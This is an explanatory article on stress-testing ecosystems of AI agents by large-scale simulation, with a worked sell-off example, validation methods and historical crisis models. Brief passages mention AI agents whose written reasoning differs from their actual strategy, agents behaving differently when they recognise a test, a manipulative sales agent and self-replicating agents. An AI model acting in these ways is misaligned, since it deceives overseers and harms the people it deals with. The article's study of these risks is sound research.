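# Large-scale simulation for stress-testing ecosystems of AI agents before deployment

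## What it means to simulate an ecosystem of agents

Simulating an ecosystem of AI agents means running many of them together in an artificial market, platform or workplace before they enter the real one, and recording what the whole group does. Most are language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions over many steps, often with memory and tools. Automated agents already deal with outsiders on behalf of companies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, gives two examples: Pactum's agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within fixed limits, and large retailers run pricing systems that respond to competitors' live prices many times a day. For now, Pactum's agents negotiate with people. As more of these counterparties become agents too, the result is an agent ecosystem,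 meaning many agents, and the people and systems they deal with, acting in a shared environment.

The usual way to test an agent is to run it alone on a set of tasks and check its conduct, but agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves this for a formal setting in which policies can send one another numbers. A policy is safe in isolation if it is safe on every input when it runs alone. The proof constructs two policies that meet this definition, because one never makes a request and the other halts on every input when it has no partner, and shows that they are unsafe together. Because the pair is artificial, how often real agents become unsafe together remains an open question.

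Reid and colleagues come to the same view from practice. Failures that arise between agents often need several rounds to emerge, spread and grow, and a question-and-answer test ends too soon to catch them. They advise assembling all the agents, configured as they will be in deployment, in a sealed-off test environment and letting them interact. Such a test is meant to reveal systemic failures, which are breakdowns of the whole system that can occur even when every agent works as designed.

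### The parts of a simulator

Researchers simulated interacting populations for decades before language models existed. Their main tool is the agent-based model, which specifies individual actors and their interactions and lets the overall outcome arise from them. The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is a small, classic example with all the usual parts. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) ran it in Mesa, a Python library for agent-based models.

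Each agent belongs to a red group or a blue group and moves to a random empty cell if fewer than 70% of its neighbours are from its own group. The environment is a grid of 20 by 20 cells, about 80% of them full. Agents affect one another only through this grid, since an agent that moves changes both the neighbourhood it leaves and the one it joins. A scheduler is the part of the program that activates the agents step by step and sets the order in which they act. This order can change the results. Traders who all respond to the same price at once may produce a different market from traders who act in turn, each responding to the price that results from the previous trader's action. The scenario is the set of starting conditions and shocks that the modeller supplies. Here it consists of the size and density of the grid, the 70% rule and a minority of 20%, with no shock. A run is one execution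 of the simulation from start to end.

Choosing which outcome to measure takes careful thought. In their simulation of Schelling's model, Blando and colleagues tracked the share of agents content with their neighbours, which rose from about 65% to nearly all within 60 steps. By that measure the simulated town does well. But the model is famous for showing that even a modest preference for similar neighbours can sharply separate groups, and a modeller who recorded only contentment would miss this.

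Every run involves chance (who starts where, which empty cell an agent lands on), so modellers repeat the run many times with different random numbers. Blando and colleagues used a statistical tool that kept rerunning the model until the 95% confidence interval for the average was no wider than 0.1. Twenty runs were enough because this model varies little from run to run.

OASIS, a simulator of Twitter/X and Reddit, has the same parts at a much larger scale, with support for up to a million language-model agents. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), lists OASIS's components, which include an agent module, an environment server, a time engine and a recommender system. The time engine acts as the scheduler. The recommender system is part of the environment because it determines which posts each agent sees.

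### Rules or language models

An agent in a simulation can follow a hand-written rule or call a language model, and the two differ first of all in computing time. Blando and colleagues measured the difference by changing one agent out of roughly 320. The other agents compared group labels, while this one received a sentence from each neighbour ("Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful") and used a language model to sort the neighbours into similar and different. The share of content agents followed the same path as before, but the computing time for twenty runs rose from about 2 seconds to 8,917, or about 7 seconds per call to the model. If all 320 agents had called the model in turn on that machine, the twenty runs would have taken about a month. Two smaller models failed preliminary checks because they sorted sentences wrongly or got stuck, and Blando and colleagues conclude that such agents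 "are not transparent replacements for symbolic rules".

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, estimates that a single run of a thousand-agent society can cost up to tens of dollars and take up to tens of hours. To reduce this, *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (2024) proposes querying the language model once for each type of agent and applying the answer to the whole group. Itkin goes further and replaces every agent with a formula of 2 to 12 parameters, fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand of the language model's decisions. This works well when all agents respond to one population-wide signal, such as an inflation rate, because the error then shrinks with the square root of the number of agents. When agents respond to their own neighbours or communities, the error stops shrinking and may even grow. *SenseWalk* (2026) argues more generally that fine detail in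 individual reasoning tends to average out in the totals, so the modeller pays for detail that does not affect the result.

Language-model agents cost more than agents that follow hand-written rules, but they add some realism because they can respond to almost anything, whereas rules are rigid in situations their author did not foresee. However, a language model that is only prompted to act as a city resident tends to reproduce its own assumptions about residents. *CityReal* (Bougie, Ye and Watanabe, 2026) simulated 3,000 inhabitants of the Tokyo area and had to steer them with short learned texts towards the behaviour in real population statistics. This is a form of calibration, which means setting a model's parameters so that its output fits known data. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) adds that such agents vary too little from one another.

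These objections concern language models as stand-ins for people, and they matter less when the simulated agent is the product. A company that wants to test its negotiating agent can put the same program into the simulation instead of an imitation of it. The simulated customers, counterparties, and market around the agent are still open to doubt.

The case for rules is stronger on transparency. *Too Human to Model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2025) takes a standard model of how a new product spreads, in which an agent adopts with one fixed probability because of advertising and with another that rises with the share of its neighbours who have adopted. This mechanism can be written in one line. The paper then considers, as a thought experiment, replacing the rule with 100 language-model agents that have names and personalities. A step in the original model represents a year, while a conversation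 lasts minutes. The agents may chat endlessly if left alone. If they are given strict criteria for adopting, they no longer need to talk at all, and the simulation is following a rule again, but with more computation.

Van Duijn and colleagues consider the messages between agents an advantage because researchers can read them at every step, while Zeng and colleagues consider them clutter. But reading the messages doesn't establish what caused the agents' behavior. Reid and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning can differ from the strategy it acts on, and van Duijn and colleagues themselves warn that a norm that seems to emerge among language-model agents may come straight from their training data. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) offers a sensible compromise. Its experiments also run rule-based agents in the same environment and across the same range of settings,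 which provides a reference in which every outcome traces back to a known rule.

### A sell-off in which no agent errs

A rule-based model simple enough to work out by hand shows how a systemic failure arises. Suppose 1,000 trading agents are each instructed to sell once, when the price has fallen past their own threshold, and each sale lowers the price by 0.01% of its starting level. The thresholds are spread evenly over falls of 0 to 20%. If an outside event lowers the price by 1%, it passes the thresholds of 50 agents, whose sales lower it by another 0.5%. That triggers 25 more sales, which lower it by another 0.25%, and so on. The feedback factor, which is the amount of further disturbance that each unit of disturbance causes, is 0.5. The falls add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.5), so the price settles about 2% down.

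If the same thresholds span only 0 to 8%, a 1% fall in price triggers 125 sales, which lower the price by a further 1.25%. Each round of sales is larger than the one before until every agent has sold. The price ends 11% down, with 1% from the original shock and 10% from the sales.

| Thresholds lie between 0 and | Sales set off by the first 1% fall | Feedback factor | Total sales | Final fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
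| 20% | 50 | 0.50 | 100 | 2% |
| 15% | 67 | 0.67 | 200 | 3% |
| 12% | 83 | 0.83 | 500 | 6% |
| 8% | 125 | 1.25 | 1,000 | 11% |

Every agent followed its instructions. If a tester ran any one of them alone with a falling price, it would sell once, at the right moment, and pass. The fault lies in the distance between the agents' thresholds, which is not a property of any single agent.

A small group would not reveal the collapse either. Ten of these agents, with thresholds over the same 0 to 8%, would lower the price by only 0.1% if they all sold. The feedback factor is the number of agents times the effect of one sale, divided by the width of the range, so it reaches 1 only at 800 agents. In a test with 400, a 1% shock would end at a harmless 2%. A modeller could reproduce the collapse with ten agents by counting each as a hundred, but that requires knowing in advance how the real sales add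 up. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) makes a related argument about AI agents that might replicate themselves. Even if a laboratory finds negative expected growth at the largest population it tests, a larger population may still take off, because agents gain from collaborating. More capable agents lower the number at which this happens.

The example also shows why variety matters. Agents from one vendor, running on one model with similar instructions, are likely to have similar thresholds. More generally, Reid and colleagues describe how copies made from a single specification have the same flaw and fail together. The similarity of language-model agents therefore distorts a simulation of human traders, but it may be accurate when the simulation is of the agents themselves.

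Repeated runs are needed when a simulation involves chance. Suppose each threshold is drawn at random from the same range of 0 to 8%, and the 1% shock is replaced by one agent selling by mistake. That sale lowers the price by 0.01%, which sets off 1.25 further sales on average, sometimes none and sometimes three or four. Standard branching-process theory implies that the chain dies out after a handful of sales in about 63% of runs. In the other 37%, everyone sells and the price drops by 10%. The average fall is a little under 4%, but practically no single run produces a fall of that size. Someone who ran the simulation five times would have about a one in ten chance of never seeing the collapse.

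### Three uses of a simulation

People simulate ecosystems of agents to show that a failure is possible, to compare designs, or to estimate how likely a failure is. Each use requires stronger evidence than the one before.

One run can be enough to show that a failure is possible. The sell-off shows that obedient agents can crash a price together, provided that real agents could have such instructions and real sales could move the price that much. The model has no buyers, who would absorb some of the selling in a real market, but the demonstration still holds as long as buyers sometimes stay away. A run in which nothing goes wrong does not show that failure is impossible, because the simulation may have left out whatever would cause it.

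Comparing designs takes many runs of each and a model that gets the difference between them right. Suppose a market operator is deciding whether to make firms set their thresholds further apart, and the modeller has overstated the effect of a sale, which is really 0.005%. With the correct figure, a 1% shock ends at about 1.3% with the wide range of thresholds and 2.7% with the narrow one. The model wrongly predicted a crash, but the wide range is still the better design. An error that affects both designs alike often preserves their ranking, while an error that affects only one can reverse it, for instance if firms respond to wider spacing by placing larger orders. Van Duijn and colleagues are similarly cautious about simulated interventions on language-model societies, which they treat as "hypothesis generators and pre-tests" that cannot replace field experiments.

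An estimate of how likely a failure is does not have this tolerance. Halving the effect of a sale, as before, cuts the feedback factor from 1.25 to 0.625 and the chance that one mistaken sale ends in collapse from 37% to almost zero. Near a factor of 1, small errors in the inputs become large errors in the answer. For example, lowering the highest threshold from 15% to 12% doubles the final fall. To turn the 37% into a chance of collapse in the coming year, the modeller must also know how often mistaken sales happen, where real firms have set their thresholds and how buyers behave in a falling market.

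These are questions of validation, checking whether a model represents the real system well enough for a stated use, and of external validity, how far a simulation's results hold in the real system. For language-model agents, these questions are mostly unanswered. Reid and colleagues find that current methods rely on simplified simulations and leave a wide gap between what testers evaluate and what happens after deployment. The estimate can also go out of date, because a firm may change its agents' thresholds when it updates them.

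## How agent-based models are checked against reality

Researchers have worked on validating agent-based models for decades, with a fairly modest aim. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) adopts the simulation methodologist Robert Sargent's standard of operational validity, under which a model is valid if its output "has the accuracy required for the model's intended purpose". For the sell-off described above, where 1,000 agents sell as the price falls past their thresholds, the model must get the feedback between sales and prices about right but can leave out the traders' personalities.

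### From the code to the forecast

Modellers first check the program for bugs, which can be mistaken for discoveries. Larooij and Törnberg note that some findings of older agent-based models turned out to be software errors. A modeller can catch many bugs by running cases with a known answer. For example, with thresholds spread over 0 to 20%, a 1% shock must end in a fall of 2%. If the program gives 3%, either the code or the algebra is wrong. When there is no known answer, a second programmer can rebuild the model from its written description and compare results.

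The modeller then compares each of the agents' rules with evidence about individual decisions, such as order records, surveys or experiments. For the sell-off, this means finding out at what losses real traders sell, and whether those levels really are spread evenly. According to Larooij and Törnberg, modellers often skipped this step and wrote rules that seemed sensible to them.

Some quantities are hard to observe directly, and calibration fills them in. One common technique, the method of simulated moments, looks for the parameters at which summary statistics of the simulation (the "moments") come closest to the same statistics in real data. It minimises

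D(θ) = [m − m̄(θ)]ᵀ W [m − m̄(θ)]

Here θ is the list of unknown parameters, m is the list of moments in the data, and m̄(θ) is the average of the same moments over many simulation runs with parameters θ. The matrix W determines how much each moment counts. Modellers often use the inverse of the moments' covariance matrix, so that a noisy moment counts for less and two moments that move together do not count twice. The computer tries a value of θ, runs the simulation many times, computes D, and keeps adjusting θ until D stops falling.

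Suppose that in the records, the price ended an average of 2.25% down after 1% shocks (standard error 0.1 percentage points), and an average of 125 agents sold (standard error 10). The modeller doesn't know the highest threshold or the effect of one sale. If the two errors are independent, D is the sum of the squared gaps between the simulated and recorded averages, with each gap divided by its standard error before squaring.

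| Highest threshold | Effect of one sale | Simulated fall | Simulated sales | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.01% | 2.00% | 100 | 12.5 |
| 18% | 0.01% | 2.25% | 125 | 0 |
| 9% | 0.005% | 2.25% | 250 | 156.25 |

Without the count of sales, thresholds up to 18% and thresholds up to 9% would fit equally well, because the size of the fall depends only on the ratio between the effect of a sale and the highest threshold. The count distinguishes the two, but with two moments and two parameters, no moment is left to test the model. With more moments than parameters, D usually cannot reach zero. If its minimum is much larger than sampling noise would explain, the model is wrong at every parameter setting.

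Modellers also check whether a model reproduces stylised facts, which are broad regularities found in many data sets. In financial markets, extreme price moves are far more common than a bell curve predicts, and turbulent days come in clusters. The version of the sell-off that starts with one mistaken sale produces rare extreme moves, since most chains of sales die out and the rest end in a 10% drop. It cannot produce clusters of turbulent days, because every run starts afresh.

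Matching one stylised fact is weak evidence that a model is right, because many mechanisms can produce the same fact. In 2005 the ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues argued for pattern-oriented modelling, in which a single model has to reproduce several patterns at once, preferably at different levels. In a market model, these could be individual orders, daily volume and the price. A wrong model is much less likely to match all the patterns than to match one.

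A forecast is the hardest test, because it uses data that played no part in building the model. The modeller fits the parameters to records up to some date, freezes them, predicts what came next, and compares the errors with those of a crude rule such as "tomorrow will be like today". Crises are hard to test this way, since a record may contain only one or two. If the agents run on a language model, the test data must also be more recent than that model's training data, because otherwise the forecast may repeat outcomes from the training data.

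### Two mechanisms behind one price record

A model can pass several of these checks for the wrong reason. Modellers speak of equifinality when different mechanisms lead to the same outcome.

Suppose the agents in the sell-off copy one another instead of reacting to the price. News that lowers the price by 1% makes 50 agents sell, and news twice as bad makes 100 sell. Each sale that other agents see prompts half a further sale on average. After the 1% news, sales again come in waves of 50, 25 and so on, adding up to 100. Each sale lowers the price by 0.01%, so the price again ends 2% down once the news is included.

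| Situation | Agents react to the price | Agents copy sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% shock | 100 sales, 2% fall | 100 sales, 2% fall |
| 2% shock | 200 sales, 4% fall | 200 sales, 4% fall |
| 1% shock, thresholds spread over 0 to 40% | 33 sales, 1.3% fall | 100 sales, 2% fall |
| 1% shock, sales hidden from other agents | 100 sales, 2% fall | 50 sales, 1.5% fall |
| 1% shock, buyers absorb all the agents' sales | 50 sales, 1% fall | 100 sales, 1% fall |

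Price and volume records from ordinary shocks, however long, are not enough to tell whether agents sell at price thresholds or copy each other's trades. A market operator who picks the wrong mechanism will also pick the wrong remedy, because spacing out thresholds does not prevent copying and hiding trades does not prevent threshold selling. The operator needs a different kind of observation rather than better calibration, such as a count of whether 50 or 100 agents sold on a day when buyers absorbed the selling. The need for such observations is the practical argument for pattern-oriented modelling.

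### What 35 studies checked

Larooij and Törnberg asked how researchers who simulate people with language models handle validation. They started from earlier surveys, followed their references, and searched the Scopus database on 27 March 2025. They kept studies in which several language-model agents interact and represent human behaviour, and dropped studies about completing tasks and software for building agents. This left 35 papers.

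They sorted the checks in these papers into five kinds:

- judgement by people or by language models of whether the agents seem human;
- loose resemblance to well-known social patterns, such as echo chambers;
- comparison with earlier models;
- comparison with data from people;
- internal consistency, such as whether results hold up when a setting changes.

Of the 35 papers, 15 relied on subjective checks alone, and 22 used only subjective checks as their primary method. Fourteen used experts, paid online workers or language models as judges. In the worst cases, researchers asked a language model to rate its own believability.

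The papers that used real data often checked the wrong thing. They tended to compare the wording of simulated and real posts. But researchers usually simulate a social media platform to learn how an algorithm or design feature changes behaviour, and for that purpose it matters more when users react and to whom. Even on a relevant measure, a simulation may match real behaviour only partly. In OASIS, a simulator of Twitter/X and Reddit, the developers found that an early like or dislike on a comment swayed later voters, but more strongly than it does among people. If simulated users are also too easily influenced in other ways, a simulation could show a runaway cascade that would die out among real users.

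None of the papers Larooij and Törnberg reviewed contained the sensitivity analysis they consider necessary, and most relied on a single run. Their review, published in a journal as *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, concludes that language models tend to worsen the old problems of agent-based modelling. Their counts stop in early 2025, and the field has grown since. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader Scopus search in August 2026 that returned 1,258 separate records, of which 68 remained after screening.

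### Believable people and wrong totals

It is now easy to make a simulated person believable. Taillandier and colleagues cite a Turing test in which judges comparing a person with GPT-4.5 took GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time. They warn that this is little evidence that the program makes decisions as people do, and that when many agents interact, small distortions in individual agents can grow or make the agents more alike.

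In the sell-off, an expert who interviews one simulated trader might find any threshold between 0 and 20% reasonable. If the language model gives all 1,000 traders thresholds below 8%, each one still seems reasonable in an interview, but a 1% shock ends in an 11% crash instead of a 2% dip. Averaging over many agents cancels most of their independent errors but not the errors they share. If the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, an average over N agents is about as accurate as an average over N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 agents therefore give only about the accuracy of ten independent ones.

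Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, tested how well language models reproduce known facts about people. They turned 15 published studies of security and privacy into 30 tests, gave the models personas matched to the demographics of the original participants, and scored the simulated populations from 0 to 100. Twelve models averaged between 50 and 64. Li and colleagues say that a score around 60 typically means the simulated population got the direction of an effect right but got its size wrong or showed too little variety.

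One item is about whether people shred or burn personal documents before throwing them away. When the personas described general attitudes to privacy, 461 of 759 agents gave the highest answer on a five-point scale, and some explained that they had no shredder. When the personas were written around the topic of the test, 754 of 759 gave the highest answer. Each of those answers is believable on its own, but no real population answers so uniformly.

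The behaviour tests compare how often agents do something under two conditions, such as revealing personal information on a casual website and on a formal one. When the ratio r between the two rates is above 1, the score is 50 + 50 × ln r / ln 100. A simulation in which the website makes no difference scores 50. The median behaviour score was 51.5, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.15. The formula as printed has no term for the size of the effect among people, so a stronger simulated effect always scores higher. Li and colleagues report some behaviour scores above 95, which would require a ratio of more than 60 and may reflect exaggeration more than accuracy.

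Larger models did not reliably score higher. GPT-4.1 came last with 50.4, while the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini scored 61.0. The newest models tested were GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, so current models could do better, but these results give little reason to expect that greater capability alone will raise scores.

Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, tested individuals rather than populations. They selected 650 real users for each of three comment languages: English, German and Luxembourgish. They hid each user's last comment and had three small open models (8 billion parameters each) predict it. Some models received a written biography of the user, some up to 29 earlier comments, some both, and some neither. The researchers compared each prediction with the real comment by length, overlap in wording, and distance in meaning, a computed score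 from 0 (identical) to 2.

Biographies alone worked badly. In English, an untuned Llama 3.1 model given only biographies wrote replies 4.9 times as long as the real ones, and their distance in meaning from the real ones was 0.513. When the model was given real past comments instead, its replies were 1.1 times as long and the distance fell to 0.428. This matters for much of the work above because most simulations create their people from short descriptions.

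Fine-tuning the models on comments from 3,800 other users helped in English, where Llama's distance from the real comments fell from 0.420 to 0.397 when it received both kinds of information about the user. But a fine-tuned model that received no information about the user reached 0.418, so most of what the tuned models got right was how commenters on that platform write in general, and knowledge of the individual added little. In Luxembourgish, fine-tuning made the replies look more authentic, but their distance in meaning from the real comments rose from 0.579 to 0.605.

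The low scores may partly reflect how hard people are to predict, since the same person might have replied differently an hour later. Schwager and colleagues did not measure how well a human who knew the user would have done. A simulation could also get nearly every comment wrong and still produce accurate totals, such as the share of angry replies, if its errors cancel out. The shredding answers are a reason to doubt that they would.

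The direction of the error also matters to a company testing its own agents. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, nearly all agents with privacy-minded personas gave false details whether or not the website linked to a privacy policy. Simulated customers this wary could make a manipulative sales agent look harmless, because few of them would be deceived.

### Sargent's and Law's procedures with language-model agents

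Some researchers apply the older procedures to language-model agents. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which language models play organisations, including six AI developers, their funders and a regulator, while consumers follow rules. They asked what happens when benchmark makers keep test questions and their weighting secret. The gap between published scores and user satisfaction shrank on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened on the other three.

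One study organised its checks around four activities that Sargent distinguishes. For the data, it rated each assumption as calibrated, anchored in evidence or simply stipulated. For the concept, it compared the design with documented incentives and listed five patterns that the simulation reproduces. It acknowledged that three of these are there by design and claimed no real-world counterpart for the other two. To verify the program, it checked that hidden quantities, such as the developers' true capabilities, could not reach any agent's prompt. For operational validity, it claimed accuracy only for the direction of each effect and the order of the conditions, not for the size of the effects.

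The rules for repeated runs came from Averill Law's work on simulation. Each condition had 50 runs with rule-based planners and 10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and matching runs shared the same random seeds to reduce the effect of chance on differences between conditions. A placebo condition delayed and hid the reporting but left the weighting unchanged. Under the placebo, each benchmark's gap widened in 40 to 70% of the Sonnet runs, about what chance would produce. Under full secrecy, all three gaps widened in all ten Sonnet runs.

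Rule-based and language-model planners agreed on the direction of the change for 12 of the 13 benchmarks. This is good evidence that the result does not come from a quirk of a language model, but it does not support the scoring rules, which both versions share and whose weights are set by assumption. Sargent's scheme also includes comparisons with the real system, but Dave and colleagues made none because nobody can observe a world in which every benchmark went private. They present their findings as hypotheses, which seems right. The procedures carried over well, but the data available for comparison limit how strong they can be.

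### Were the older models any better?

This holds language models to a standard that rule-based models rarely met. Larooij and Törnberg describe a replication crisis in which researchers could almost never reproduce older models. They also describe rules based on little more than the modeller's intuition.

Still, rule-based models are easier to repair. A critic who doubts the 20% figure in the sell-off example can change it and rerun the model in seconds. A language model has no such number to change, and the thousands of runs needed for a proper sensitivity analysis take far more computation. Language models also weaken one kind of evidence. If a rule-based model produces echo chambers without any rule about them, this is mild evidence for its rules. With language-model agents, the pattern may come straight from the training data.

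Researchers also often made weaker claims for the older models. Schelling's model of segregation, for example, never had to match a particular city. Poor validation matters more when a simulation whose agents have names, memories and conversations looks like a forecast. Taillandier and colleagues accept language-model agents for serious games and, under certain conditions, for exploring hypotheses, but they consider precise predictions from unconstrained language models unsupported.

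### When the simulated agent is the real one

All of this evidence concerns language models that stand in for people. Larooij and Törnberg excluded agents built to complete tasks, and both tests of simulated users measured how far their behaviour differed from people's. But a company testing its own trading or negotiating agent can put the agent itself into the simulation, much as engineers connect a real control unit to a simulated vehicle.

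When a simulation runs the actual AI agents, a simpler check replaces the one on the agents' rules. Researchers check whether the agent in the test is the same as the agent in use. It must have the same model version, instructions, tools and memory, and it must behave as it would in deployment, which it may not do if it recognises that it is being tested.

The real component also helps with equifinality. A tester can feed the agent a falling price and record when it sells. The tester can then hold the price still, show the agent other agents' sales, and see whether it copies them. These two experiments tell apart mechanisms that no price record could. If they show that the thresholds run up to 18%, the effect of a sale is the only unknown left, and the 2.25% fall is enough to calibrate it at 0.01%.

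The rest of the simulation remains a model. The company still has to calibrate the market's response to a sale, and it usually cannot include its competitors' agents. If language models play the customers, their behavior needs to be compared with that of real people, as with any other simulated population.

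## What agent-based models have and have not foreseen in real crises

How far a company can trust the simulated market around its agent depends partly on how such models have performed in real crises. The publication date matters most, because a forecast published in advance can turn out to be wrong, while a researcher who explains a crash afterwards can adjust the model until it reproduces what happened.

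### Nasdaq's move to decimal prices

In March 2001 Nasdaq began to switch the minimum step in its share prices from a sixteenth of a dollar, or 6.25 cents, to one cent. To find out the effects in advance, it worked with BiosGroup, a consultancy in Santa Fe, which ran a simulated version of the exchange for nearly three years, according to CIO Insight's *Case Study*.

*An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market* (Outkin, 2012) describes the model, which Outkin helped to build. It has a single stock whose true value follows a random path. Investors receive a noisy reading of that value and trade on it or on recent price trends, while dealers post the prices at which they will buy and sell. Some dealers learn from experience, and new strategies enter when a dealer goes bankrupt. The team calibrated the model with Nasdaq's audit trail, which records the dealer behind each trade. For some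 dealers, simple rules reproduced their real behaviour with a precision of 60 to 70%.

The central mechanism is a strategy the team called parasitic, in which a trader outbids a dealer by the smallest step allowed. If a dealer offers to buy at $20, a rival who wants to trade first must offer at least 6.25 cents more per share under the old steps, but only one cent more under the new ones. The smaller step makes it cheap for rivals to jump ahead, and dealers who post serious offers lose trades to them. In the simulation, when many traders used this strategy, smaller steps made the price follow the true value less closely.

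| Prediction made before the change | What followed, according to Outkin |
| --- | --- |
| Prices will reflect true value less well | Strong but indirect evidence in favour |
| Volume will rise, by 15% to 600% | Not among the results he lists as confirmed |
| The effect on investors' wealth may be ambiguous | Strong signs that some types of investor did not benefit |
| Dealers' strategies will shift abruptly | Unambiguous support |
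| The gap between buying and selling prices may cluster at certain values more often | Nasdaq's own 2001 study found significant clustering of quotes |
| Parasitic strategies may become more effective | The same study found more stepping ahead of customers' orders |

Outkin's slides for a later talk, *Nasdaq Modeling and Complex Systems Prediction* (2019), count five of the six predictions as correct. That score is generous, because Outkin graded his own team's work and a prediction that something "may" happen can hardly fail. The team had also already seen dealers shift strategy abruptly in 1997, when the minimum price step shrank from an eighth of a dollar to a sixteenth. The prediction of parasitic strategies is the most impressive success, because it came from the mechanism and not simply from an earlier pattern in the data.

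The team presented a paper on its tick-size simulations in March 2000, a year before the change. Six years after the change, *Validation*, a chapter in Darley and Outkin's (2007) book on the project, compared the predictions with the outcome. A cleaner test became possible in 2016, when American regulators widened the price step to five cents for a sample of smaller companies and left a control group at one cent. *An application of agent-based modeling to market structure policy* (Collver, 2017) applied an agent-based model to this pilot, but only to show that the approach was feasible and only after the pilot had begun. A forecast published beforehand could have been checked against the control group, which would have separated the effect of the wider step from other changes in the market.

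Outkin also lists ways traders can invalidate a prediction once the rules change. They can withdraw, trade elsewhere, lobby the regulator or open their own trading venue. A simulation of one stock on one exchange leaves out most of these.

### The British economy under lockdown

On 21 May 2020, two months into Britain's first lockdown, a group in Oxford released a forecast that the economy would be 21.5% smaller in the second quarter than in the last quarter of 2019. The first official estimate was 22.1%. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) compares this forecast with others from the same month.

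| Forecast from May 2020 | Fall in GDP | Error, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pichler and colleagues | 21.5% | 0.6 too small |
| Bank of England | 30% | 7.9 too large |
| Median of institutions and financial firms | 16.6% | 5.5 too small |

Their model has 55 industries, each represented by one firm, and a single household that represents all consumers. This makes it closer to a table of trade between industries than to a full agent-based model, although its firms follow rules of thumb, as agents do. Each simulated day, firms hire or dismiss workers, order supplies, produce what their staff and stocks allow, and divide their output among customers in proportion to their orders.

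The difficult part was deciding which inputs a firm can do without. In the national accounts, steelmakers buy from restaurants, presumably for canteens and client dinners. A model that treats every input as essential would therefore cut steel output when restaurants close, while one that lets inputs replace one another freely would let a steelmaker make up for missing iron with more restaurant meals. To avoid both errors, Pichler and colleagues asked 30 industry analysts which inputs each industry could manage without for two months.

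To test how much of their success was luck, they then reran the model with all 30 combinations of six versions of the lockdown's direct effects and five assumptions about essential inputs. Two combinations predicted a collapse of about 50%, and the other 28 missed by up to about 10 points in either direction. The assumed size of the shock usually mattered more than the assumption about inputs. The version that worked best had not been designed for Britain. Pichler and colleagues think it did well because it captured closures that the rules did not require, such as those of car factories.

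The accurate total also hid large errors for individual industries, which partly cancelled out. In the original forecast, the average error for a single industry was about 14 percentage points. Even the improved version put vehicle manufacturing at 63% of its normal level when the true figure was a little over 20%, and air transport at about 50% when it was 3%. But the model got some less obvious cases right. Lockdown hardly affected a group of scientific and professional services directly, yet their output fell to about 75% of normal because their customers ordered less, and the simulation reproduced this.

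Simulations of the epidemic itself caused a much fiercer dispute. In March 2020 Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if the government did nothing and nobody changed their behaviour. The government did act and people did stay at home, so the actual death toll cannot test that projection, though critics later compared the two and called it a failed forecast. They had a better case about the program, which was years old and poorly documented while ministers were relying on it. Outside researchers reran a cleaned-up version and got similar results, but this did not show that the inputs were right. In 2021 Wouter Edeling and colleagues varied those inputs and found that modest uncertainty in them led to much larger uncertainty in the projected number of deaths.

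Researchers have gone further with ordinary economic forecasting. In 2009 the economists Doyne Farmer and Duncan Foley still called useful forecasts from an agent-based model of a whole economy "ambitious", in a passage quoted in the slides *Developing a Unified Agent-Based Modeling Framework for Forecasting and Policy Analysis*. A decade later a group in Austria had built such a model, with millions of agents, from national accounts, census data and business records. They compared its forecasts with those of two standard kinds of model, vector autoregressions (VARs), which predict each quantity from recent values of all the others, and DSGE models, which derive the economy's path from the decisions of households and firms that plan ahead.

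In a working paper, Poledna, Miess and Hommes (2020) reported that their agent-based model could compete with standard models and significantly outperform them in the long run. The published article, *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-based Model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023), claims only that it can compete. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* extends the approach to all 38 OECD countries and adds housing markets and more detailed credit.

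These tests rely on data that were not used to fit the model, but the researchers designed the model already knowing roughly what had happened. Performing as well as the standard models is also weak evidence that a model can foresee crises, since the standard models gave very little warning of the 2008 crash.

### Leverage and the housing bubble

The best-known agent-based account of that crash, *Leverage Causes Fat Tails and Clustered Volatility* (Thurner, Farmer and Geanakoplos, 2009), came out in August 2009, almost a year after Lehman Brothers failed. The mechanism in its model is the margin call, a lender's demand that a borrower repay part of a loan because the asset securing it has lost value.

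Suppose a fund has $100 of its own, borrows $900 and buys $1,000 of shares. Its leverage, the value of its shares divided by its own wealth, is 10, the most its bank allows. If the price falls by 1%, the shares are worth $990 and the fund's own wealth drops to $90, so its leverage is now 11. To return to 10, it must sell $90 of shares, leaving $900. A 1% fall has forced it to sell about 9% of its holding, which pushes the price down further. A fund that has not borrowed doesn't have to sell and can buy when shares are cheap.

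The model has ten such funds, many traders who trade almost at random, and investors who move money towards funds with good recent returns. In calm periods, the funds that borrow most earn most and attract more money, so average leverage slowly rises. Eventually an ordinary dip in demand triggers margin calls at several funds at once, and the price collapses. The dips that start crashes are no larger than many others that don't.

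In the model by Thurner and colleagues, price changes stay close to a bell curve when funds don't borrow. With leverage limits of around 10, extreme falls become slightly more common than in real American shares, and a limit of about 7.5 gives a close match. Thurner and colleagues also tested a rule under which banks protect themselves by tightening their limits when prices become turbulent. For limits between 7 and 15, this rule caused more defaults because every fund had to sell at the same time.

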